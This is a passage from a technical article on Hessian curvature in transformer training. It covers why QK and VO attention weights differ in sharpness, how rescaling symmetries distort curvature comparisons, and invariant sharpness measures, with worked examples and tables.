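where p is the probability that the model gives to the token at that position and x is the vector that enters the output layer. Suppose the model always gives a common word a probability of 5% and a rare word 0.001%. For the same vectors x, the common word's row has about 4,750 times the curvature. At initialization all tokens have similar probabilities, so this difference must develop as the model learns which tokens are common. That happens very early in training, before induction heads form.

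### Do these differences explain Adam's advantage?

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that differences between blocks are an important cause of Adam's advantage over SGD, though not the only one. Their most direct test used a four-layer MLP that classified handwritten digits. They multiplied each layer's output by a constant to make the blocks less alike. SGD did worse as the constant grew, while Adam was unaffected.

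Tomihari and Sato offer a mechanism by deriving upper limits on the number of steps needed by gradient descent and by sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by the same amount. Both limits grow with an average of the blocks' top eigenvalues. Each block counts in proportion to its squared gradient norm for gradient descent, and to its number of weights for sign descent. If one block holds 1% of the weights and has a top eigenvalue of 100 and a gradient norm of 10, while a second block holds the rest and has a value of 1 for both, the average is about 99 for gradient descent and 2 for sign descent. These are upper limits based on different measures of convergence, so their ratio does not predict an actual speed-up.

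A competing explanation attributes Adam's advantage to rare tokens, whose loss falls slowly under SGD. Tomihari and Sato found that SGD also lagged behind Adam on a task with two almost equally common labels, so rare classes cannot fully explain the gap.

Batch size poses a problem for both explanations. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens at several batch sizes. With careful tuning, SGD matched Adam at a batch size of 64 but did worse than Adam as batch size increased. In a one-billion-parameter model trained at a batch size of 16, SGD did better than Adam. Changing the batch size does not change the architecture or the curvature at initialization, so differences between blocks cannot by themselves determine which optimizer does better. Those differences may still matter when batches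 are large and gradients contain little noise. Srećković and colleagues observed a similar dependence on noise in a simple quadratic loss with dissimilar blocks.

In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to images, genomes and graphs. Adam again overtook SGD as batches grew, at a batch size that depended on both the data and the architecture. SGD could even beat Adam on an image transformer, so they conclude that unlike components are not enough for Adam to win. This seems to conflict with the 2024 results, in which ViT-base had the largest differences between blocks and SGD did badly. But the newer image transformer used different normalization and other recent changes, so its blocks may have differed less than those of the 2024 model. The researchers also tuned momentum as well as the learning rate.

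The dispute is therefore about how the differences affect an optimizer. It gives no reason to doubt that they exist, and their existence is what matters for locating transitions.

### A baseline for each type of weight

Normalization weights usually have the highest average sharpness of any parameter block, and VO matrices are often sharper than QK matrices, whether or not a transition is taking place. Finding a transition therefore requires comparing each block's sharpness with its own earlier value and with that of other blocks of the same type at the same training step.

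Suppose measurements before and after a suspected transition give these invented values:

| Block | Before | After | Change | Typical change for its type | Change relative to its type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK weights of one head | 2 | 6 | × 3 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| VO weights of the same head | 20 | 32 | × 1.6 | × 1.5 | × 1.07 |
| Normalization weights in the same layer | 4,000 | 4,400 | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | × 1 |

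Only the head's QK weights clearly changed differently from other weights of the same type, even though their curvature is the lowest and rose the least in absolute terms. The normalization weights have the highest curvature and the largest absolute rise, but they changed exactly as other normalization weights did.

Dividing by a block's own past value removes the permanent difference between types, but not changes that affect the whole model, such as a new learning rate or the gradual narrowing of differences between blocks. Dividing by the typical change for the block's type removes much of that shared change. The median is a safer typical value than the mean, because several heads may take part in the same transition and would raise the mean. In a Post-LN model, where gradients can vary with depth, the comparison blocks should also come from nearby layers.

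Embedding weights are harder to judge because a model usually has only one token embedding matrix. Researchers can compare it with the embedding matrices from runs with other random seeds, or compare the rows of tokens with similar frequencies.

Early transitions are also difficult to identify, because the usual differences between weight types may not have settled yet. The GPT-2 and LLaMA runs used batches of 480 texts with 1,024 tokens each. With batches of that size, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads form after about 390 million tokens, or 800 steps. The order of the weight types also emerged within the first 1,000 steps. If one head's QK sharpness rises at that point, the cause could be either the induction transition or the emergence of that general order. Telling them apart would require closely spaced checkpoints and the values of other heads.

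## Why do query-key and value-output weights have different curvature?

In GPT-2 and LLaMA models, QK weights are flatter on average than VO weights. Both belong to the same attention heads and receive gradients through the same later layers, so the difference has to start inside the head. Changing the VO weights usually changes the head's output directly, while changing the QK weights only moves attention from some tokens to others. Moving attention has little effect if those tokens have similar values, or if one token already receives nearly all the attention.

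### The Hessian of one attention layer

Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derived the exact Hessian of a single self-attention layer with squared loss. Their formulas are easiest to follow for one head at one position. Let x be the vector at that position and x₁, x₂, … the vectors the head can attend to. Q and K are the query and key matrices, and V is the product of the value and output matrices. The score for token j is (Qx)·(Kxⱼ)/√d, where d is the dimension of the query vector. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights aⱼ, and the head's output is y = Vm, where m = Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ is the attention-weighted average of the vectors.

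Here m is the first of the attention moments, which are summaries of the attended vectors:

- The mean, m = Σ aⱼxⱼ, is their weighted average.
- The variance, C = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − m)(xⱼ − m)ᵀ, measures how far they spread around that average.
- The third moment, T, multiplies three copies of (xⱼ − m) instead of two and measures how lopsided the spread is.

Now suppose a small training step changes V by ΔV, or Q by ΔQ. To first order, the output changes by

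value weights: ΔV m

query weights: V C Kᵀ ΔQ x / √d

The second formula reads from right to left. ΔQ x is the change in the query. Kᵀ maps this change to a direction in input space, and attention shifts toward inputs that lie further along it. C maps that direction to the resulting shift in the attention-weighted mean, and V maps the shift to a change in the output. With squared loss, the Gauss-Newton part of the curvature is proportional to the squared length of the output change, averaged over positions.

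The remainder of the Hessian depends on how far the output deviates from this linear approximation. The output is exactly linear in V, so the value block has no remainder. The query block has a remainder because the softmax is nonlinear, and this remainder contains the third moment. In the table below, the name of each quantity stands for its typical size.

| Diagonal block | Gauss-Newton part | Remainder |
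|---|---|---|
| Value | mean² | 0 |
| Query | V² × variance² × K² × x² / d | error × V × third moment × K² × x² / d |

The key block has the same form, with Q in place of K. The remainder also contains the error (the difference between the output and its target), so it can be negative and is zero when the fit is exact.

The variance and third moment are both zero when all the attended vectors are identical or when the head gives one token all of its attention. In either case the whole query block vanishes, but the value block generally does not. Because C also appears in the gradient, the QK gradient vanishes too. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) showed this at initialization for identical vectors, a condition known as rank collapse. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) recovers the result and notes that it applies only at initialization, because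 training updates break the symmetry that the derivation assumes.

Real heads have separate value and output matrices, so the curvature of each also depends on the size of the other, as in the two-weight network. Queries and keys also multiply each other, which adds a term to the Hessian block that couples them. This term's eigenvalues come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, like the 1 and −1 at the saddle of the two-weight network. Measuring the query and key matrices separately would miss this term, so it is safer to also measure them together as one parameter block.

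### How the blocks grow with the input

These formulas predict how curvature changes if every input vector becomes s times larger. The mean grows as s, so the value block grows as s². In the query block, the variance grows as s² and x as s, so their product grows as s³, and the Gauss-Newton part, which squares that product, grows as s⁶. In the remainder, the third moment grows as s³ and x² as s², which gives s⁵ if we ignore changes in the error. The attention weights also change with s, but they stay between 0 and 1.

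Ormaniec and colleagues tested these rates at initialization on a one-layer GPT-2-style model with an MLP but no layer normalization. The task was adding five-digit numbers, with cross-entropy loss. They varied the input scale s by changing the standard deviation of the embedding weights, and measured the overall size of each block, repeating every setting 20 times. The value block grew as s² and the query block as about s⁵, so doubling s multiplied the first by about 4 and the second by about 32. The formulas held beyond the squared loss and isolated attention layer for which the researchers had derived them.

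The exponent of 5 matches the remainder, which suggests that the remainder made up most of the query block in this model. The squared-gradient estimate leaves out the remainder, so it could miss most of a head's query curvature, at least early in training.

In models with several layers, blocks at every depth followed the same rates as long as the standard deviation was below 1, the range that the researchers consider realistic. Above 1, higher powers appeared in deeper models.

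### The effects of softmax and normalization

In a smaller version of the same model, with vectors of length 16, the entries of the query block were about a hundred times smaller than those of the value block. When Ormaniec and colleagues removed the softmax and used the raw scores as attention weights, the two distributions of entries became very similar. Most of the change was in the query block, which shows that the softmax had been keeping the query block's entries small.

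One proposed explanation for the original gap is that the inputs are smaller than 1 and the query block contains higher powers of them. This explains the gap, but not why removing the softmax mainly affects the query block. Without the softmax, the Gauss-Newton parts of both blocks grow as s⁶, so judging by the exponents alone, the value block should change a lot.

The derivative of the softmax may also help explain why query-key weights have lower curvature. Raising the score of token j by a small amount ε changes the output by ε × aⱼ × (value of j − average value), where aⱼ is the attention on token j, whereas without a softmax the change would be ε × (value of j). The average is subtracted because any attention that token j gains must come from other tokens. Gauss-Newton curvature depends on the square of the derivative, so if attention is spread evenly over all 17 tokens in a sequence,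 the factor aⱼ = 1/17 reduces the curvature by a factor of about 290. Most positions attend to fewer than 17 tokens, so the typical reduction would be smaller, but it could still account for much of the gap between query-key and value-output curvature.

Removing the softmax also removes the remainder from the query block, so that block can no longer have negative curvature. In this one-layer model, any negative curvature within a standard head's query block comes from the softmax.

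Adding layer normalization before attention brought the rates at which the two blocks' curvature grows with input scale much closer together. Making the embeddings larger then has much less effect on what the head receives. The blocks can still differ in sharpness, because the GPT-2 and LLaMA models in which VO weights were sharper than QK weights already had normalization before attention.

### The Hessian of a full transformer layer

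*Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) extends the derivation to a full layer with one attention head, an MLP, residual connections and layer normalization after each block. Any change the attention weights make to the head's output now passes through the first normalization, then the MLP and the residual path around it, and finally the second normalization. These steps are the same for Q, K and V. They can enlarge or shrink all three curvature blocks, but the difference between QK and VO weights still originates in the attention moments.

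The normalization steps also add curvature. Each one divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so halving that standard deviation doubles the derivative and quadruples the Gauss-Newton curvature of the weights before it. Because normalization is non-linear, the layer's output is no longer exactly linear in V, and the value block gains a remainder. Ormaniec and colleagues saw something similar in their deeper models, where the value block had a remainder in every layer except the top one.

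Petrov and colleagues checked their formulas against automatic differentiation and found relative errors of about 10⁻⁷. They also derived upper limits on the attention blocks. The limit for the query block grows as the sixth power of the input norm. Their proof for the value block gives the second power, which agrees with the earlier result, but the summary in their theorem lists the fourth power.

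The upper bound on the Gauss-Newton part of the query block also shrinks with the cube of the sequence length, and Petrov and colleagues suggest that this may stabilize training on long texts. But the proof uses the softmax derivative for uniform attention, and a head that divides its attention between two tokens has the same curvature at that position whether the text contains 100 tokens or 10,000.

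In a one-layer image classifier trained on handwritten digits, the value block had the largest entries both before and after training, although entries grew overall. This agrees with the formulas, but two snapshots of one small model cannot show how the blocks changed in between.

### A head choosing between two tokens

Suppose a head gives attention weight p to one token and 1 − p to another. Their values are the numbers v₁ and v₂, and their difference is D = v₁ − v₂. The output is y = pv₁ + (1 − p)v₂, the target is t, and the loss is ½(y − t)².

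Let z be the first token's score minus the second's. The softmax gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), and y changes at the rate p(1 − p)D. The Gauss-Newton curvature is the square of this rate:

curvature in the score z = p²(1 − p)²D²

The output changes with v₁ at the rate p, so the curvature in v₁ is simply p².

The remainder for z is (y − t) × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)D. The factor 1 − 2p comes from the third moment and is zero when the head attends equally to both tokens. If the first token has the right value, so that t = v₁, the numbers for D = 1 are:

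| p | Score: Gauss-Newton part | Score: remainder | Score: total | First value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | −0.0648 | −0.0567 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.0081 | 0.0072 | 0.0153 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.98 |

As the head's attention p to the right token rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the Gauss-Newton curvature in the score falls from 0.0625 to about 0.0001, while the curvature in the first value rises from 0.25 to 0.98. The total curvature in the score is negative when p is below one third, so a head that still gives the right token little attention can have negative curvature in its QK weights. The Gauss-Newton part would not show this because it is never negative.

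### QK curvature should rise and then fall

The factor D² matters at the start of learning because moving attention between the tokens barely changes the loss while the two values are nearly equal. If D grows from 0.1 to 1 while p stays at 0.5, the Gauss-Newton curvature in the score rises from 0.0006 to 0.0625, and the curvature in the first value stays at 0.25. If p then grows to 0.99, the curvature in the score falls to 0.0001, and the curvature in the first value rises to 0.98.

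This suggests that in a head that learns to select particular tokens, QK curvature rises as the values become useful, peaks while attention is still divided, and falls once attention is sharp, and that VO curvature rises as attention sharpens and then stays high. If attention starts out spread over hundreds of tokens, p is close to zero for each, and the early increase in p adds to the rise in QK curvature.

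This prediction is an inference from the formulas, and Ormaniec and colleagues did not test it. They measured curvature at initialization and noted only that attention moments could help explain how the Hessian evolves during training. Testing the prediction would require measuring the curvature of individual heads at many checkpoints. If it is right, the timing of those checkpoints matters a great deal, because a head that has just completed a transition would have unusually low QK curvature and would fall near the bottom of a ranking by curvature.

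A similar pattern appears in the first derivatives. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, studied a one-layer model in which some tokens reveal the answer and others do not. Let α be the share of attention on the informative tokens. Under idealized assumptions about the data, they proved that the strength of the QK weights grows at a rate proportional to

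α(1 − α) × strength of the VO weights × a factor that shrinks as predictions improve

If the QK and VO strengths both start at zero, the QK weights cannot change until the VO weights have begun to grow. Later, as attention sharpens, the factor α(1 − α) slows the QK weights. The theorem describes learning speed rather than curvature, but both depend on VO strength and on how divided the attention is.

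### Where the prediction could fail

D² is positive whether moving attention to the first token would help or hurt, so a rise in QK curvature shows only that the values now differ in a way that affects the loss. Whether they have become useful depends on the gradient and the target.

The example also treats the score as a weight. In a real head, the score is a product of queries and keys, and the curvature of the query weights contains the factor K². Sharper attention usually requires larger scores, so K may grow with p. Suppose the score z is the product of one query weight and one key weight of equal size. The Gauss-Newton curvature in the query weight is then z × p²(1 − p)²D², and its peak moves from p = 0.5 to about p = 0.74. The curvature still falls beyond that peak, because the softmax factor shrinks exponentially with the score while K² grows only in proportion to it.

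*Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (Yoshihara, 2026) shows that if the top attention score exceeds all the others by at least Δ, the other tokens together receive at most (number of tokens − 1) × e^(−Δ) of the attention. With 1,024 tokens, that limit is 4.6% for a gap of 10 and 0.03% for a gap of 15.

Sharper attention sometimes comes with higher curvature rather than lower. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) trained an image transformer and suddenly lowered the softmax temperature, which divides every attention score, from 1 to 0.1. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, attention in the first layer became much sharper, the largest singular value of the whole model's Hessian rose past the limit for stable training, and training became unstable. The same change at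 epoch 50 sharpened attention less, and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy.

In the two-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 can raise or lower the Gauss-Newton curvature. It multiplies the effect of every score by 10, which contributes a factor of 100 to the curvature, but it also changes p. If the original scores differ by 0.1, p rises from 0.52 to 0.73 and the curvature rises from 0.062D² to 3.9D². If they differ by 1, p rises from 0.73 to 0.99995 and the curvature falls from 0.039D² to about 0.0000002D². A sudden drop in temperature can therefore raise curvature wherever scores were close. Zhai and colleagues measured only whole-model curvature, so we can't tell from their result whether the QK weights were responsible.

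Low QK curvature also doesn't mean that a head is stable. Yoshihara trained GPT-2 small with different constraints on its weight matrices. In both runs that left the size of the attention matrices unconstrained, the largest singular values of those matrices grew explosively, and then training became unstable. Yoshihara proposes that large attention scores saturated the softmax, but the study did not measure the scores or gradients directly.

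Attention may also stop sharpening early. In one experiment, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed α and trained only the value and output matrices. The loss came close to zero with just 20% of attention on the informative tokens, and raising that share beyond 40% reduced it little further. At α = 0.4, α(1 − α) is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, so sharpening to that point would not lower QK curvature. How far attention sharpens also depends on the learning rates. In simulations of their theory, attention on the informative tokens came close to 100% when QK weights learned 100 times as fast as VO weights, but stayed nearly uniform when they learned one-hundredth as fast. The loss approached zero in both cases.

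Cross-entropy loss also lowers curvature as the model becomes confident in the right token, because the curvature of the loss with respect to the output shrinks, whereas it stays constant with squared loss. This lowers the Gauss-Newton curvature of QK and VO weights together, so the ratio between them is more informative. In the two-token example, dividing the curvature in the score by the curvature in the first value cancels the loss curvature and leaves (1 − p)²D². With D = 1, this ratio falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0001 at p = 0.99. In a real head, the loss curvature cancels only approximately, because QK and VO weights can move the output in different directions.

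A measurement for a whole head also averages over many positions. Suppose p starts at 0.5 at every position, then rises to 0.99 at 90% of them. The average Gauss-Newton curvature with respect to the score falls only about tenfold, to about 0.0063D², although it falls more than 600-fold at the positions where p rose.

A head's attention moments depend on its own weights and on what earlier layers write into the residual stream. As a previous-token head forms, it can increase the variation among the vectors that a later induction head attends to. The variance C then grows, and the induction head's QK curvature can rise before any of its own weights have changed.

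## Can curvature be compared fairly between layers?

Raw curvature values depend partly on how a network's weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't change what the network computes. Suppose one multiplies an attention head's query matrix by 10 and divides its key matrix by 10. Attention scores depend only on products of queries and keys, so the model's outputs stay the same. But the keys are now ten times smaller, so a given change in the query matrix moves the scores only a tenth as far. The query matrix's gradient falls 10-fold and its curvature 100-fold, while the key matrix's gradient and curvature rise by the same factors. The query matrix could therefore drop from the top of a curvature ranking to the bottom, although the head still attends to the same tokens.

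### The rescaling argument

The two-weight network has the same property, because its output is the product ab:

| Quantity | a = 2, b = 1 | a = 20, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output and loss | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Gradient, first and second layer | 1 and 2 | 0.1 and 20 |
| Curvature, first and second layer | 1 and 4 | 0.01 and 400 |
| Cross-layer block | 3 | 3 |
| Eigenvalues | 5.85 and −0.85 | 400.02 and −0.01 |

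In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this kind of rescaling to challenge the idea that networks generalize well because training finds flat minima. They studied networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive factor α multiplies its output by α, so one can multiply the weights before it by α and divide the weights after it by α without changing the network's output. This divides each gradient entry in the first layer by α and multiplies each entry in the second by α. A Hessian entry involves two weights and is scaled once for each. Entries within the first layer are therefore divided by α², entries within the second are multiplied by α², and the two factors cancel in cross-layer entries. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled to make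 the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large while the network computes the same function.

Their example carries over only partly to the MLPs of current language models. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) points out that the outputs of GELU and SiLU, the usual replacements for ReLU, do not scale in proportion to their inputs. But in gated MLPs, the output of one matrix does not pass through the non-linear function, so multiplying that matrix by a constant and dividing the MLP's output matrix by the same constant still leaves the MLP's output unchanged.

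### Symmetries of attention heads

Attention weights can be transformed by any invertible matrix A, not just a single factor, without changing the function. If the query matrix Q becomes AQ and the key matrix K becomes A⁻ᵀK (the inverse transpose of A times K), the two changes cancel in every attention score. The same works between the value and output matrices. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) describe these changes in *Hide & Seek* as symmetries, meaning changes to the weights that leave the function the same. Wang and Wang (2026) proved in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* that, apart from reordering the heads, standard attention has no other symmetries for typical weights. They counted more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters.

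The position encoding can restrict the query-key symmetry. Sinusoidal encodings leave it intact, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. Rotary encodings, which LLaMA uses, split each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotate every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The matrix A must be compatible with all of these rotations, and Wang and Wang show that this typically leaves one rotation and one scaling per pair. For a head with 64-dimensional queries, the symmetry shrinks from 4,096 dimensions to 64. It is still possible to multiply the queries by 10 and divide the keys by 10, and the value-output symmetry does not change.

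Query-key normalization rescales every query and key to a standard length before the dot product, so multiplying the query matrix by 10 doesn't change the dot products, even if the key matrix stays the same. Apart from such changes of scale, A can only rotate or reflect the queries and keys, and learned scales after the normalization restrict A further.

One can also move scale between layer normalization and the matrices that follow it. If one multiplies the normalization's learned scale and shift by 10 and divides the following query, key and value matrices by 10, the outputs stay the same but the curvature of the normalization weights falls 100-fold. Normalization weights therefore rank highest in sharpness partly because their learned scales start at 1 by convention.

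### The size of the problem in trained models

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled the heads of trained models by different factors, checked that the predictions had not changed, and re-ranked the heads by gradient norm. Across 66 tests on language-understanding tasks, the median overlap between the old and new top three was one head. In the largest of 14 pruning tests, Kim used such rankings to remove 22 heads from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier. The two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%, close to guessing.

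Kim chose these factors deliberately, but ordinary training seems to produce much milder imbalances. In eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. Curvature changes with the square of the factor, so balancing would change a matrix's curvature by at most about 43%. That could reverse the ranking of two heads with similar values, but it could not create a tenfold difference between them.

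The rough balance arises partly because the loss is constant along a symmetry, so the gradient has no component in that direction. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) states this result in general form. For a query-key pair, plain gradient descent with small steps therefore changes the squared norms of both matrices by the same amount, so norms that start equal stay nearly equal. AdamW does not follow this rule exactly because it uses a separate step size for each parameter.

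Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, also pushes the layers' weights towards similar sizes. In the two-weight network its penalty is proportional to a² + b², which is 5 for the first version in the table and about 400 for the second. The two versions are therefore equivalent only if the penalty is rescaled too, an objection that *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) raised against Dinh and colleagues. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) found that flatness in image classifiers quickly returned to typical values when training continued after a rescaling. Models altered after training are less predictable, since some compression methods deliberately rescale paired matrices.

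### Weights whose scale has no effect

Normalization creates a second problem, which appears even when one follows a single matrix through training. If the loss is the same for w and λw, for every positive λ, then differentiating L(λw) = L(w) once and then again gives

gradient at λw = (gradient at w) / λ

Hessian at λw = (Hessian at w) / λ²

This happens because only the direction of w matters, and a step of fixed length turns a long vector through a smaller angle than a short one. If the norm of a normalized head's query matrix grows from 10 to 20 while its direction stays the same, its gradient norm halves and its curvature falls to a quarter. The landscape would look flatter, although the model computes exactly what it did before.

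The weight norm often grows this way because the gradient is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, a plain gradient step of length s changes the norm from ‖w‖ to √(‖w‖² + s²), so the norm rises at every step unless weight decay offsets it. If weight decay more than offsets this growth, the weights shrink and their curvature rises, which can make training unstable.

Query-key normalization makes each head's query and key matrices scale-invariant in this sense. Without it, most individual matrices in a Pre-LN model are not scale-invariant, because their outputs are added to other terms. But if all the weights that write into the residual stream grow by the same factor, the stream also grows by that factor, and every later normalization cancels the growth. The curvature of all these weights then falls together. This does not hold when the model reuses its embedding matrix as the output layer, as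 GPT-2 does.

### Measures that correct for scale

The simplest correction is to multiply a block's curvature by its squared weight norm. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues proposed this in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In the two-weight network, both layers get the value a²b² = 4 in either version. For scale-invariant weights, rescaling by λ multiplies the squared norm by λ² and the curvature by 1/λ², so their product stays the same. Petzka and colleagues tested the measure on small image classifiers whose layers they rescaled by random factors between 5 and 25. The rescaling did not change the measure's correlation with generalization, but it made raw curvature's correlation very weak.

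The correction fails when the factors differ within a matrix. A query matrix with two rows, each with a squared norm of 1 and a trace of 1, has a corrected curvature of 2 × 2 = 4. Multiplying the first row by 10 and dividing the matching key row by 10 changes the query matrix's squared norm to 101 and its trace to 1.01, which raises the corrected curvature to about 102. Multiplying each row's trace by its own squared norm and then adding the results avoids this, giving 2 both before and after the rescaling.

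Relative flatness goes one step further by including pairs of rows. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, give the formula as

Σ (row s · row s′) × trace of the Hessian block for rows s and s′

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows. If a matrix A mixes the rows of Q, the dot products and the Hessian blocks change in opposite ways, and the sum stays the same. Relative flatness would therefore suit query matrices well, but researchers usually compute it only for the weights between a network's final features and its classifier.

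Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in the loss when one perturbs every weight in proportion to its own size. It accounts for rescaling each coordinate by a separate factor, and *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) shows that it also accounts for the rescalings in image transformers. Mixing coordinates still changes it. For example, suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. Rotating both by 45 degrees makes them (0.71, 0.71) and keeps the score at 1. But with relative perturbations of total size ρ, the score can change by 1.41ρ before the rotation and by only ρ after it.

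da Silva and colleagues remove this dependence with geodesic sharpness. They treat all equivalent versions of a head as one point, and measure the length of a perturbation with a formula that gives the same result for every version. For two single weights G and H, the squared length is (ΔG/G)² + (ΔH/H)². They leave out perturbations that only move between equivalent versions, and then search for the largest rise in the loss within a given distance.

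In 72 image transformers, adaptive sharpness had a rank correlation of −0.41 with the gap between training and test error, compared with about −0.7 for this measure. In 35 BERT models, the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.28 or 0.38, depending on the length formula. Sharper image transformers therefore tended to generalize better, while sharper BERT models tended to generalize worse. All of these values describe whole models after fine-tuning, and it is unknown how the measure behaves for a single head during a transition.

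Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, divide out the scale by measuring the trace of F⁻¹H, where F is the Fisher information matrix and H is the Hessian. A rescaling changes both matrices in the same way, so the changes cancel. But F has no inverse when the block contains both halves of a symmetric pair, because moving along the symmetry does not affect the predictions. Also, for cross-entropy, F equals the Gauss-Newton part of H, so F⁻¹H is close to the identity matrix wherever the rest of H is small, and its trace is then close to the number of weights. In practice, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal entries of both matrices and acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant.

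The next table shows which measures of a head's query-key curvature stay the same when matching changes to queries and keys cancel.

| Measure | One factor per matrix | One factor per coordinate | Any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace or largest eigenvalue | No | No | No |
| Average curvature per weight | No | No | No |
| Curvature × squared weight norm | Yes | No | No |
| Adaptive sharpness | Yes | Yes | No |
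| Relative flatness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fisher-based sharpness, full matrix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geodesic sharpness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Averaging over weights corrects only for the size of a block. Multiplying the trace by the mean squared weight corrects for both size and scale. Adding random noise of 1% of the block's typical weight raises the loss on average by about 0.00005 times this product.

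For a query-key pair, the geometric mean of the two traces, √(query trace × key trace), takes even less computation. Rescaling doesn't change it, because one trace is divided by c² and the other is multiplied by c². Twice the geometric mean is the smallest sum of the two traces that rescaling by a single factor can produce. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses the same idea in a measure that takes the lowest Hessian trace among equivalent rescalings. A ratio between a head's QK and VO curvature is safer if it uses the geometric mean for each pair.

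Even a perfectly invariant measure of curvature does not let us compare the importance of different layers. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial data and found that tighter boundaries between classes made the minima sharper, even when the models generalized perfectly. They conclude that sharpness depends on the function a model has learned. By the same reasoning, a head that picks out one exact token may be sharper than a head that averages over many, regardless of which one is changing.

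### Shifting every output score

Corrections that use the weight norm can make the curvature measure depend on weight changes that don't affect the model's predictions. Adding the same vector to every token's row in the output layer shifts all the scores at a given position by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The Hessian of the output layer doesn't change either, but the norm of its weights does. For example, two rows of one weight each, 1 and −1, have a squared norm of 2. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9, with a squared norm of 202, so curvature times squared norm becomes 101 times as large.

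*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) raises this objection to a common shortcut for relative flatness, which replaces the exact formula with an upper bound containing the squared norm. The shift leaves the exact value unchanged but can make the shortcut's value arbitrarily large. Even the standard practice of setting one class's row to zero by subtracting it from every row doubles the shortcut's value on average. When Opazo enlarged the shift and used the shortcut as a training penalty, models that had made identical predictions made different ones after a single update.

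Subtracting the average row from every row (centring) before computing the norm removes the problem. In five image classifiers that Opazo trained normally, the uncentred value was initially only 10–12% too high, and weight decay reduced the excess during training. But centring does not make the shortcut accurate. In small transformers trained on modular addition, the centred value was more than 100 times the exact one.

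### Comparisons that work with raw values

Raw curvature is the right measure for questions about the optimizer, because the optimizer moves the raw weights. The stability limit of plain gradient descent, a curvature of 2 divided by the learning rate, applies to these raw weights. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses the raw largest eigenvalue for this reason, but notes that this eigenvalue can be arbitrarily large if one matrix has a small norm. The second version of the two-weight network needs a much smaller learning rate than the first. For AdamW, the calculation must also include each weight's separate step size.

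Following one block over a short interval is also reasonable if one records the norms of its weights. Suppose a head's QK curvature triples over 200 steps while the norms of its query and key matrices change by 5%. A uniform change of scale could account for a factor of about 1.1, so most of the rise must have another cause. Singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches in each direction, are a stricter check, because a matrix can stretch in one direction and shrink in another without changing its norm. Rotating the queries and keys together doesn't affect the comparison, because it leaves gradient norms, traces and eigenvalues the same.

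Curvature can be compared between heads in the same model at the same step when the differences are large. With the imbalances that Kim found in public models, rescaling could distort the ratio between two heads' query curvatures by a factor of up to about 1.7. The distortion has no such limit in comparisons between a query matrix and a normalization weight, or between models with different normalization.

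The sign of the curvature is more reliable than its size, because none of these rescalings or matrix changes can alter how many of a block's eigenvalues are positive, negative or zero. In the two-weight network, the negative eigenvalue goes from −0.85 to −0.01 but stays negative. If a head's QK block has negative curvature at one checkpoint and none at the next, a change of scale cannot explain the difference.

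## What do interactions between layers show that single layers miss?

When an ability needs two layers to work together, the curvature that starts its growth can lie entirely in the Hessian block that couples them. For example, at the saddle of the two-weight network (a = b = 0), only the cross-layer block, which is −1, shows the direction in which the loss falls. The trace of the whole Hessian also misses that direction because it sums only diagonal entries.

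### A circuit with three parts

An induction circuit has more than two parts. A simplified model represents it with three scalars: a for the previous-token head in the first layer, b for the QK weights of the induction head in the second layer, and c for that head's VO weights. The loss is ½(1 − abc)², so the circuit works only if all three parts are present. At a = b = c = 0, every entry of the Hessian is zero, including the cross entries, so the landscape looks flat even from the complete matrix.

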